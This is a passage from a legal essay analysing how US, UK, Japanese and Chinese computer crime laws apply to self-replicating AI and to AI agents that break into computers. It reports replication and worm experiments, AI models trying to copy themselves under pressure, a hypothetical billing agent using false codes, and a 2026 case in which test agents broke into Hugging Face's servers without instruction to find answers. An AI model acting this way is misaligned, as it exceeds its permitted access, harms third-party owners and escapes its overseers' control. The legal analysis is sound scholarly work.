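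In *不正指令電磁的記録の解釈と該当性判断枠組*, an article on interpreting the Japanese offence, Mieno wrote that people had feared from the start that the offence would deter programmers, and that this fear came true when the authorities pursued a series of Coinhive users in 2018. According to Ueno's *コインハイブ事件と不正指令電磁的記録に関する罪*, an article on the Supreme Court's decision, some similar cases had apparently ended in fines through a summary procedure before the acquittal. Mieno argued that courts should also consider whether a program had done any actual harm, and how much.

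These laws make different exceptions. Japan's exception for "legitimate grounds" is broad enough to cover security research, but researchers have to predict what a court will consider legitimate. California exempts acts that are within the scope of a person's lawful employment and reasonably necessary for their work. That could protect the staff in Case 3, but not a hobbyist running the same test at home.

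In the UK, researchers rely mainly on consent and may attack a computer if its owner has agreed. Consent is less useful to someone who publishes a worm's code for other defenders but believes criminals will probably use it too, because section 3A has no express exception for research. China's Article 286 has no express exception for virus research either, but a researcher whose program stays inside the laboratory should be safe because the program causes no serious consequences.

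### The five cases under the four laws

Laws that define the offence by the kind of code still require a guilty person, but they can apply earlier. In Japan, police can arrest a worm's author before the worm has run anywhere, and the UK's section 3A has a similar effect. In China, making the program is also a crime, but only once it has caused serious consequences. In California, the offence begins when someone introduces the program into a computer.

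An earlier act is useful against the author in Case 1, who already intends the worm to spread. It is much less useful against the developer in Cases 2 and 3, who trained the model to make a useful product. Training a model for that purpose is, if anything, harder to call criminal than running a badly sealed test. The table gives the likely result in each case.

| | California § 502 | UK Computer Misuse Act | Japan art. 168-2 | China art. 286 |
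|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: a person releases an AI-driven worm | Guilty of knowingly introducing a contaminant | Guilty if they intended impairment or were reckless about it | Guilty, even before release | Guilty if it disrupts computers and spreads |
| Case 2: an agent with a lawful task breaks in | User not guilty without knowledge of the harmful code | User not guilty without knowledge of the unauthorised act | User not guilty without the necessary purpose | User probably negligent at most |
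| Case 3: a model escapes from a test | Staff not guilty; the employment exception may also apply | Staff not guilty unless they knowingly direct the model after its escape | Staff not guilty without the necessary purpose | Arguable if they knew the model could spread and do damage |
| Case 4: a copy without an operator makes more copies | Only a person who knowingly introduced an earlier copy | Only a person who knowingly caused the unauthorised acts; indirect damage counts under section 3ZA | Only a person who made, supplied or ran it for the prohibited purpose | Only a person who intentionally made or spread it |
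| Case 5: an AI copies itself to rented capacity | Probably no offence if it alters only the customer's own data | Probably no offence, unless the customer knew the host had not consented and was at least reckless about impairment | Probably no offence | No offence unless it is destructive and disrupts computers |

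## Which acts of AI replication the statutes cover

Under those four laws, the user in Case 2 and the staff in Case 3 would mostly escape conviction because they lacked the required knowledge or intent. A prosecutor who could prove a guilty mind would still have to show that somebody did what the statute forbids. For most CFAA offences, that means showing that a person accessed a computer or caused a transmission, that permission was missing and, for the damage offences, that the copy did damage. Whether a prosecutor can show these things depends on how the AI system gets from one machine to another, a process researchers have now observed many times.

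### What the experiments have shown

Researchers at Fudan University claimed in 2024 that AI systems could copy themselves. Some later experiments are more relevant to computer crime law because the AI also had to break into the machine that received the copy.

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues reported running their AI-driven worm 15 times, for seven days each, on a sealed network of 33 machines. On average, the worm took administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, about 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations. The conditions favored the worm because every machine had at least one exploitable flaw and none had active defenses.

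The researchers gave the worm the goal of spreading to as many machines as possible. They divided each attack into eight phases, and their software checked that the model had finished one phase before letting it start the next. The model chose which weaknesses to try and how to exploit them. Several times, it rewrote the worm's code after an attack failed, although nobody had told it to. The experiment still resembles Case 1, because people built the worm to spread and started it. Mogensen (2026) reported in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* that the researchers used a model anyone can download for free. A criminal who did the same would not need an account with an AI company, so investigators would have one less source of records.

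Air and colleagues gave their agents a prompt that named a server and told them to break in, take login details and install a working copy of a model there. The agents had to find the server's security flaw and decide how to move the files. Excluding runs where a model refused, open models succeeded in up to 33% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%. Claude could not reach its own weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so it installed a copy of Qwen, an open model.

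In the longest test, the researchers gave one prompt to one agent on a machine in Canada. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, copies were running in the United States, Finland and India without human intervention. Each copy passed the original prompt to the next. The later copies look like Case 4, where a copy that no one operates makes further copies, except that each was still following a human instruction to spread.

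RepliBench (2025), a set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, splits replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, according to Air and colleagues' summary. People set each task separately, so the results show that the model had many of the necessary skills, but not that it could use them together in a single crime.

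A person asked for the copying in all three projects, so none of them demonstrated AI-initiated replication. Air and colleagues also describe experiments that come closer. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. Since the models already had that access, this resembles Case 5 more than a break-in. The UK institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The evidence that models can replicate is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they will do so unasked.

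### Who enters the computer?

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered who accesses a website when an AI agent does the browsing. The case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, is a civil suit under the CFAA and California's section 502. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site.

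Amazon tried to block Perplexity's Assistant, sent the company a letter telling it to stop, and then sued. In March a district judge granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban, after finding that Amazon was likely to win. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, and that permission from Amazon's customers was not enough.

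The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4. According to the law firm WSGR, the court looked at which computers communicated with Amazon's and found that the user's browser did but Perplexity's servers never did. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not be the one with access, because the CFAA requires a person and the Assistant "is a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in a criminal statute in favor of the accused. They worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary users into criminals.

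Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on August 18, according to Yona of FindLaw. A software industry group supported the request, arguing that the panel had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If the disputed statement concerns how those servers communicate with Amazon's, the accusation could undermine the ruling, which is only preliminary.

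The decision helps the prosecutor in Case 1. If a person who shops through an agent accesses Amazon, a person who releases a worm to break into computers presumably accesses those computers too. The decision is less favorable to the user in Case 2, whose agent broke into a supplier's server when asked to collect prices. The court's reasoning suggests that the user accessed the server, even though the user may know less about the break-in than anyone. The user could reply that Comet's customers had at least asked to go to Amazon, whereas nobody asked the agent to enter the private part of the supplier's server.

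The developer's position in Case 2 may depend on where the agent runs. If it runs on the user's laptop, the developer can make Perplexity's argument. If it runs in the developer's data center and connects to the supplier from there, the developer's own computers make the contact. WSGR advises companies to avoid such direct connections. The agent's location would be an odd way to decide who committed a break-in, since the same model could carry out the same attack from either place. But the Ninth Circuit did not say that only the connection mattered. According to the law firm Shumaker, it left open whether a company could control an agent closely enough to "gain entry" itself.

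In Case 3, a model escapes from a test. The developer is also the user, and the attack starts from the developer's own machines, so access is easier to attribute to the developer than it was to Perplexity.

The court's reasoning leaves a gap in case 4. The court observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently", because it needs the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions (ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026)). A copy with its own weights on a captured machine needs neither. If only a person can access a computer, and no person is using the copy, there may have been no access, and clauses (B) and (C) of the CFAA's damage provision would not apply. A prosecutor would have to argue that whoever started the chain is still using the tool. That argument is convincing if they told it to spread, as Air and colleagues did, but much less so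 if they told it to collect prices.

### Who causes the transmission?

Clause (A), which covers transmitting "a program, information, code, or command", avoids this difficulty because it does not require access, and *Amazon v. Perplexity* did not interpret it. A file of weights is information, even if a court hesitates to call it a program. The commands an agent sends while breaking in are also transmissions, so a prosecutor does not have to wait until the weights are transferred.

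The weights may not come from the attacking machine. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public library of models, without anyone suggesting it. A defendant might argue that Hugging Face sent the file. The prosecutor could answer that the agent sent the command to fetch it, and that sending the command is enough.

It also makes no difference whether an AI installs its own weights or another model's. Strictly speaking, Claude did not replicate when it installed Qwen, but a server owner who finds a stranger's model on the machine has the same complaint in either case. The distinction could matter more in China, where prosecutors can more easily prove serious consequences if a destructive program copies itself.

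Under *Sullivan*, the person also does not have to send the exact code that does the harm. This helps the case against someone whose worm rewrites itself as it spreads, as Guan and colleagues' worm did.

Proximate cause narrows the word "causes," which could otherwise cover too many people. The break-in in Case 2 would not have happened without the user's request or without the developer's decision to train the model. The prompt may be the best evidence of proximate cause. In Air and colleagues' long test, the third break-in followed from the same written instruction as the first, which makes it hard for whoever wrote the instruction to call the result remote. In Case 2, the prompt would also lead investigators to the user, but it would show that the user had asked for something else.

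### Does a quiet copy do damage?

Suppose an AI system breaks into an architecture firm's server and installs a copy of itself. The copy runs only at night and pauses whenever an employee needs the processor. Nobody notices for three months. The firm's data is intact and its machines work as fast as before, so someone defending the copy could argue that it has not impaired anything.

"Any impairment" under the CFAA includes more than a visible slowdown. The Department of Justice gives the example of a program that secretly records typing. The architecture firm's server now runs software that its owner did not choose and cannot see. If the intruder also took administrator-level control, as the agents did in both break-in experiments, the owner can no longer rely on the machine's reports.

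The copy also takes up storage and memory. The larger Qwen model in Air and colleagues' experiments occupied about 119 gigabytes, at roughly one byte per parameter, and running a model takes a lot of graphics processor (GPU) memory. A captured machine may also work for more than one copy. Guan and colleagues' worm used its captured GPU machines to serve weaker devices too, so the demand on those machines could grow as the worm spread.

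A defense lawyer could use the rule of lenity here too, arguing that "impairment" must mean more than a change the owner did not want. That is a good argument if the intruder only saved a file of weights to an empty part of a disk and never ran it, but the prosecution has the better case if the copy ran. A felony would then be easy to prove if the system had spread widely, because damage to ten computers is enough. On a real network, an average run of Guan and colleagues' worm would have damaged twice that many.

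If a court found no damage, the prosecutor could instead charge computer fraud, which has a $5,000 threshold for stolen computing time. Air and colleagues put the rental price of the hardware for the larger Qwen model at $5 to $8 an hour, so a copy running around the clock would pass the threshold in about four to six weeks. The smaller models need hardware costing $1 to $2 an hour, so a single copy would take at least three months.

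### Valid and stolen passwords

An agent that enters a computer through a software flaw plainly has no permission. Permission is less clear when the agent uses a password, because the computer accepts it. Air and colleagues' agents took login details from a badly protected website and used them to log in to the server. Guan and colleagues' worm shared the passwords it found with all its copies, so a later copy could log in to a machine without attacking anything.

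A later copy that logs in with a stolen password still accesses the computer without authorization, because the password doesn't carry the owner's permission. In the language of *Van Buren*, the gate is down for anyone to whom the owner has not given access, even if they have a working password.

It is harder to say how the statutes apply when a person lends an agent their own password. An office worker might give an agent a login for the company's file server and GPU cluster. If the agent starts a second copy of itself on the cluster, it is using access the worker already had, so the company may have a disciplinary matter but probably not a hacking case. If the agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to reach the payroll system, it goes beyond that access, because the worker could lend it only the permission they had themselves.

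In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the district court thought a computer's owner may admit a customer but exclude the customer's agent. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) gave that view some support. In that case, the Ninth Circuit held that a company could not keep using Facebook members' accounts, even with their consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. The 2026 appeals panel in *Amazon* could have clarified the question, but according to the law firm ZwillGen, it distinguished *Power Ventures* and did not decide whether Perplexity's conduct was authorized. The panel noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service.

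Amazon is now relying on those terms. In September it also blocked Muse, an agent made by Meta, and showed Muse's users a message saying that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Constantin notes that Amazon's moves against both companies rest on contract law rather than hacking law. Contract law may work against a shopping agent whose maker Amazon can identify and sue, but it is much less useful against a copy that nobody admits to running.

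### Copying without breaking in

In Case 5, an AI copies itself to computing capacity rented through a valid account. Suppose a translation company runs an AI agent on a rented server, using an openly available model. The company gives the agent the login for its hosting account so that the agent can rent more machines when work piles up. One weekend the agent falls behind, so it rents a second server, downloads the same weights from Hugging Face, installs its own agent software and starts another copy of itself. Nobody told it to do this, and the company learns of it from the bill.

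This is AI-initiated replication, but it is very hard to find a computer crime in it. The hosting company had given the agency access, and the agency had given the agent its login. Sending weights and commands to the new server was a transmission, but the agency had rented the server to run software, and customers pay to be able to fill a server's disk and processor. The weights were free for anyone to download. The only loss is the rent, which the agency had agreed to pay.

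The result would be the same if the agency's director had planned every step. Businesses start extra copies of their software all the time, and an offence broad enough to cover this case would make much of ordinary cloud computing illegal. But a system escaping its operator's control could take the same steps. Hardware costs $1 to $2 an hour, so a modest sum would keep a copy of one of the smaller models running for weeks, and the first sign of trouble might be an unpaid bill rather than a break-in.

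Breaking the hosting company's terms of service would not by itself be enough for a federal charge. But if the company told the agency in writing to stop and closed the account, and the agency knowingly kept using the machines through another login, a prosecutor could argue that the agency no longer had permission.

A model that copies its own secret weights to a rented server does not break into the hosting company's machine, but it may have entered a closed part of its developer's computers to get the file. The developer would then be the victim of the unauthorized access, and if none of its employees or users had arranged it, there would be no one else to charge. Outside computer crime law, prosecutors might consider wire fraud if someone used a stolen card or a false identity to rent the server, or theft of trade secrets if someone took confidential weights.

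## Whose intent counts when the AI chose the act

At the oral argument in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia. The Ninth Circuit did not need to answer, because it decided the appeal on who had accessed Amazon's computers. A court trying someone for a break-in that an AI chose would have to find a guilty mind, and under present law it can look for one only in people and in companies that act through them. Criminal law has several doctrines, most of them older than computers, for holding one person responsible for what someone else did.

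### Innocent agents

A man who sends a six-year-old into a shop to take a phone is guilty of theft, even though the child is too young to be guilty of anything. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent. The federal version of this rule, 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), punishes anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves. In *United States v. Ruffin* (1979), the Second Circuit held that such a person is as guilty as if they had committed the crime directly.

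Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, call AI the "quintessential" innocent agent because it can carry out a criminal act but cannot have a guilty mind. A defense lawyer would probably not help the accused by objecting that the *Model Penal Code* refers to an innocent "person", which an AI is not. Section 2(b) mentions only an act, and a court needs no doctrine about agents to convict a burglar who opens a safe with a drill.

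The accused must still intend the crime. If a customer asks a courier to collect a parcel and the courier steals one instead, the customer set the theft in motion but did not willfully cause it. The user in Case 2, whose agent breaks into a supplier's server while collecting prices, is in the same position. The result changes if the user saw that the prices required a login, did not have one, and told the agent to get them anyway, because that user wants the break-in even if the agent chooses the method.

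The staff in Case 3 may well have told their model to break into something, since developers test hacking skills on practice servers. But they intended it to enter their own server, which is lawful, and did not willfully cause the attack on a stranger's machine. In Case 4, where a copy that no one operates makes more copies, a prosecutor can use the doctrine against someone who started the chain wanting it to spread. If nobody wanted that, there is no guilty person to whom the doctrine can apply.

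In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes an AI agent that hires people through platforms such as Fiverr and Upwork. Suppose the AI pays a freelancer to plug a small computer into an office network, and the freelancer believes it is a routine upgrade. The freelancer is an innocent agent in the traditional sense, but the instructions came from an AI whose user may have asked for something lawful.

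### Choosing not to know

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if the person strongly suspected it and took care not to confirm it. The leading authority is *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which the Supreme Court borrowed the rule from criminal law. A Hong Kong company had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The Court held that the accused must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so recklessness is not enough.

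Suppose the user in Case 2 watched the agent break into one company's server last week and thinks it will very likely do so again. Before sending the agent to the supplier, the user switches off the activity log to avoid seeing how it gets the prices. This is probably wilful blindness, but it would not be if the user had switched off the log to save disk space.

A finding of wilful blindness would help prosecutors under California's section 502, which requires knowledge. It would help less under the CFAA. Under clause (A), it might establish that the user knowingly caused a transmission, but the prosecutor would still have to prove intent to cause damage. Clauses (B) and (C) require intentional access, and wilful blindness can replace knowledge but not intent.

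In Case 3, a developer who never checks whether the test environment has an outside connection is careless, not wilfully blind. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against a manager who receives an alert about outgoing traffic and forbids the team to trace it. But by then the model has escaped, so the prosecutor would also have to prove a later act by the manager, such as giving the model more computing power. The same problem arises in Case 4. If the person who started the first copy sends every complaint from a hosting company to the junk folder, that may show they knew the copies were spreading, but knowing is not a crime without an act or a duty to stop them.

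### After the second or third break-in

The lawyer Elimu Kajunju, quoted by Johnson, thinks companies cannot plead ignorance after several break-ins. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, similarly told the Associated Press that someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage is responsible for what it does, even if they didn't want it to hurt anyone (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). Nelson was not sure he would call AI models unlocked tigers.

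*People v. Knoller* (2007) shows both the strength of this argument and its limits. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. The dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs in about 30 incidents, and several people warned her about them. She kept walking them unmuzzled until they killed a neighbor. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the California Supreme Court held that malice required only awareness that she was endangering someone's life, as Just Security explains.

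Knoller did not want her neighbor to die, and the prosecutor did not have to prove that she did. A developer that ignored 30 escapes would be in a very similar position. But the CFAA's damage offences require a stricter mental state in this respect than murder does in California. They require either intended damage or an intentional entry, so the same evidence of ignored warnings would not be enough.

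Even where recklessness is enough, a conviction is far from certain. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire involving its Pinto car, arguing that executives had known the fuel tank was dangerous and put cost ahead of safety. The jury acquitted Ford. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

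Repeated incidents can also create a kind of statistical knowledge. Suppose a model gets out of its test environment about once in 5,000 runs. An engineer who starts one run knows of a small risk, but over 50,000 runs the developer should expect about ten escapes and can be practically certain of at least one. A prosecutor might call that knowledge, but it concerns the total number of escapes rather than the particular computer named in the charge. A large construction company can be almost as sure that some worker will die over the next twenty years, and nobody accuses it of knowing homicide.

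A prosecutor would have a better case against the developer if the model escaped nine times out of ten. Wayne LaFave's treatise on criminal law, which Mukherjee and Chang quote, counts a result as intended if the person knows it is substantially certain to follow. The Senate committee behind the 1986 CFAA offence wanted a stricter test, under which entry must be the person's conscious objective, so the developer could still argue that they lacked intent.

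Foresight can still be evidence of intent. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the case of a man who had encouraged a friend to attack someone, the UK Supreme Court rejected three decades of case law that had treated foresight of a crime as sufficient for an accomplice's guilt. Jurors may infer intent from foresight, but they must be satisfied that the intent existed. In Case 2, if the agent had broken into five suppliers' servers and the user had kept the prices each time and sent it out again with the same instructions, a jury might conclude that the user wanted the break-ins.

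### Accomplices need an offender

"Natural and probable consequences" is the name of two different rules, one of which is about evidence. Mark Rasch relied on that rule when he said the law presumes people intend the natural results of their actions. But in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors the law presumes this, because the prosecution must prove intent. Jurors may still infer intent themselves, which is easy to do about a person who releases a worm but not about a person who asks for a price list.

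Under the other rule, an accomplice to one crime is also guilty of a further crime by the main offender if that crime was a foreseeable result of the first. In *People v. Luparello* (1986), a man in California asked friends to get information about a former lover from an acquaintance "at any cost". They shot the acquaintance dead, and a court upheld the man's conviction for murder. The *Model Penal Code* rejects this rule, and California has since abandoned it for murder.

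Luparello was guilty as an accomplice to his friends, who had committed murder. A user might well tell an AI agent to get a supplier's prices at any cost, but an agent that breaks into a server commits no crime under present law, so the user in Case 2 has no offender to be an accomplice to. The rule fails in Cases 3 and 4 for the same reason.

Aiding and conspiracy charges fail for a similar reason. Under *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), a helper must do something to further an offence and intend to make it easier to commit. Conspiracy requires an agreement with at least one other person. Federal courts have held that a person who plots only with a government informer is not guilty of conspiracy, because the informer doesn't really agree. A plan made only with an AI is an even weaker basis for a conspiracy charge.

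If the user did want the break-in, the user is an offender, and a prosecutor could ask whether the developer helped. Knowing that some customers are criminals would not be enough to make the developer liable. Just Security contrasts the managers of the classified advertising site Backpage, who edited prostitution advertisements and coached the people placing them, with the delivery company FedEx. Prosecutors accused FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as its other customers. A developer selling a general-purpose agent looks more like FedEx, unless it has, for example, taught users to get around its safeguards against hacking.

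### What a company knows

Companies can be guilty of crimes through their employees. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), an assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favored shippers, and the Supreme Court upheld criminal liability for the railroad too. For the company to be liable, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

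An AI agent could easily meet those two conditions. If the user in Case 2 is a retailer, the agent was doing the retailer's work and the retailer wanted the prices. According to Johnson, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on one AI break-in would read like an indictment if the word "employee" replaced "AI agent". The substitution shows well how serious the conduct was, but it also adds what the AI case is missing, which is an intent that a court can attribute to the company. An employee who breaks into a server has that intent.

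Peterson and Nolette, writing on the legal site Mondaq, quote a federal appeals court's statement in *United States v. Philip Morris* (2009) that corporate liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". They add that even if the law treated an AI as having intent, that intent would be hard to prove, because investigators often cannot determine how an AI reached a decision.

Some courts are more willing to combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not file the required reports. The First Circuit approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, reasoning that a company could otherwise avoid knowing something by dividing the information among its employees.

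This could matter in Case 3. One engineer knows that the test environment has a faulty connection to the internet. A second knows that the model looks for such faults, and a third knows that tonight's test will run unattended. None of them sees the danger, but together they know enough to expect an escape. Under *Bank of New England*, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew of the danger. A court following *Philip Morris* would ask which employee had the guilty mind. Even the *Bank of New England* approach would show only that the company knew of a risk, because combining three people's knowledge does not create an intention that none of them had.

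### Reckless about the entry

Recklessly running a dangerous AI is not enough to violate clause (B) of the CFAA's damage provision. The clause punishes reckless damage, but only when it results from intentional access, which clause (C) also requires.

Suppose one operator sends an agent into a hospital's server to read a file, ignoring a serious risk that it will crash the appointment system, and the system crashes. The operator intended the entry and was reckless about the crash, which is a crime under clause (B). A second operator gives an agent ordinary office work, knowing there is a one in three chance that it will break into a hospital's server along the way. The agent breaks in and crashes the same system. The second operator was reckless about both the entry and the damage, but has not committed this offence because clause (B) requires the entry to be intentional.

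The essay *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* says, "There's no such thing as negligently hacking someone." It rejects an argument it attributes to the legal news site Above the Law, that the model meant to get in and that its intent satisfies the statute. The essay objects that this treats the model as a person. The argument also leaves the human defendant's intent unproved. Above the Law is right that the CFAA does not require malice or a wish for profit, but the defendant must still intend the unauthorized access, just as a burglar without malice must still intend to enter the house.

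A prosecutor might have a stronger case against the user in Case 2 than against the staff in Case 3. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the user accessed the supplier's server, and the user meant to visit it. If "intentionally" applies only to the access and not to the missing permission, the user intentionally accessed a server and part of that access was unauthorized. Thaw criticized this loose reading.

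The user has two good replies. First, intending to read a public page is not the same as intending to enter a closed part of the server, which has its own gate under *Van Buren*. Second, the Senate committee chose the word "intentionally" to protect people who open files by mistake. The Department of Justice's policy on knowledge would also make a federal charge unlikely. In Case 3 the prosecutor's argument fails earlier, because the staff never meant to visit the stranger's machine.

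### Is there a gap?

The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish argue in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that prosecutors could already charge a company under clause (B) if it deliberately disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves the model connected to outside networks. They cite *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case in which a court found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update caused unintended damage to a car's system.

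Cohen and colleagues' argument is persuasive about the damage, since disabling a safeguard is a human choice and often a documented one, but it does not establish intent to gain access. Porsche sent its update to the cars on purpose, and Morris built his worm to get into other people's machines, so neither case involved a defendant who had only risked gaining access. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI causes the intrusion.

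Peterson and Nolette believe the gap exists both in computer crime and beyond it. They imagine a struggling hospital that uses an AI agent to bill the government, with instructions to maximize the hospital's income and obey the law. After some months, the agent starts using false codes that inflate the bills. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and no human acted that way. At worst, the staff were negligent in failing to catch it. A prosecutor could not simply convict the manager in charge either, because due process generally forbids punishing people without some personal blame.

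Krook calls the same difficulty a "responsibility gap", the philosopher Andreas Matthias's 2004 term for harm done by machines whose makers can neither predict nor control them. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may have to act. In the UK, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap where someone negligently or recklessly releases a system that can cause such harm (*OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*).

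Peterson and Nolette expect part of the gap to close without new legislation. They suggest that as people get used to AI agents, jurors will develop a better sense of right and wrong in using them, and may come to find that someone in the hospital acted "knowingly". They may be right about juries, but this would be a poor way to change a criminal statute, because people would learn that the word had a wider meaning only when a jury convicted one of them. Under the rule of lenity, courts should also resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

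Mukherjee and Chang propose a middle course. They do not want to make AI a legal person. Instead, courts would examine how an AI system works and use the findings as evidence about the people who built and used it. They call this "operational agency" and divide it into three parts:

- The goals built into the system, such as what its training rewarded, are evidence of its makers' intent.
- Its ability to predict results, including any warnings in its logs, is evidence of what they could foresee.
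- Its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

The method can also divide blame between developers and users. If a user defeats sound safeguards with a malicious prompt, most of the blame falls on the user. If a naive user makes a harmless request and the safeguards fail in a way the developer knew about, most of it falls on the developer. Case 2 could be an example of this.

This is a sensible guide to gathering evidence, and prosecutors could use much of it now. It is weakest on intent. Suppose the developer in Case 3 rewarded its model for retrieving hidden files from practice servers, and the model learned to look for them on other people's servers too. The prosecutor has to prove that someone wanted the model to attack a stranger, but the training records show only that the staff wanted it to be good at breaking into practice servers.

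The second part has a similar weakness. Suppose the model logged, an hour before its escape, that a faulty connection would probably let it reach the internet, and nobody read the entry. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the developer as having constructive knowledge, meaning that the law would treat it as knowing what it should have known. Constructive knowledge is a familiar basis for a negligence claim, and their five case studies come from civil rights, antitrust and other fields outside criminal law. But an unread log does not show that any employee knew of the danger, let alone intended the break-in.

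Mukherjee and Chang accept that, under their method, there would be no fault if a reasonable developer could not have predicted the behavior and the safeguards were sound. They also accept that new kinds of behavior may be hard to trace to particular design choices. In Case 4, a prosecutor might have to trace the conduct of a fourth-generation copy, running on a stranger's computer with code that earlier copies had rewritten, to a decision somebody made before the first copy started.

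## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents as a test of the law

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the company that runs the public library of models. Nobody had instructed them to break in or stayed involved while they did it. In earlier hacking with AI, people had done both to some degree, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The Hugging Face break-in is the closest incident so far to Case 3, in which a model under test leaves its developer's environment and copies itself to a stranger's machine.

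### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, and agents that got stuck began looking for the answers on other companies' computers.

The agents reached the internet on July 8, according to OpenAI's technical report. Two days later, one of them found login details for 14 Hugging Face accounts left exposed in a public dataset. By July 13, agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's "server workers", taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign involved about 17,600 recorded actions over roughly four and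 a half days.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement, according to Lawfare. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21. On August 26 it published the technical report, and the outside research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour.

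Anthropic reviewed its old test records and announced at the end of July that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations, two of which had not noticed. By late September, Meta and Google had each disclosed an intrusion during testing, according to Tucker. OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government health website, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*.

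### Breaking in without copying

No model appears to have copied itself in any of these incidents. In its account of the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI does not mention any agent moving a model's weights to another company's computer, and Tucker describes the other companies' incidents as break-ins, not copying.

The agents came closest to replication when they installed a small control program on Hugging Face's servers. The program checked for new commands every five seconds, ran them and sent back the results. The models that wrote the commands stayed on OpenAI's computers. This is closer to a botnet like Mirai than to AI-initiated replication, except that no human was giving the commands.

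The break-ins still matter for self-copying AI because an AI system normally has to break into someone else's computer before it can copy itself there. In the experiments by Guan and colleagues and by Air and colleagues, people had told the AI to break in. At Hugging Face, the agents broke into a company's working servers without being told to.

The legal problem would also have been much the same if an agent had installed a working copy of the research model on one of the 41 workers. A prosecutor would have had better evidence of damage, but no better evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted to enter Hugging Face's computers.

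### The CFAA applied to Hugging Face

Most of the elements are easy to prove. Hugging Face's servers were connected to the internet, so they were protected computers. The agents had no permission to enter the private parts of those servers, and they got in with other people's login details and through flaws that Hugging Face did not know about. Before continuing the attack, one agent reasoned that it was "arguably unauthorized", as quoted in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That reasoning doesn't show what any person at OpenAI knew.

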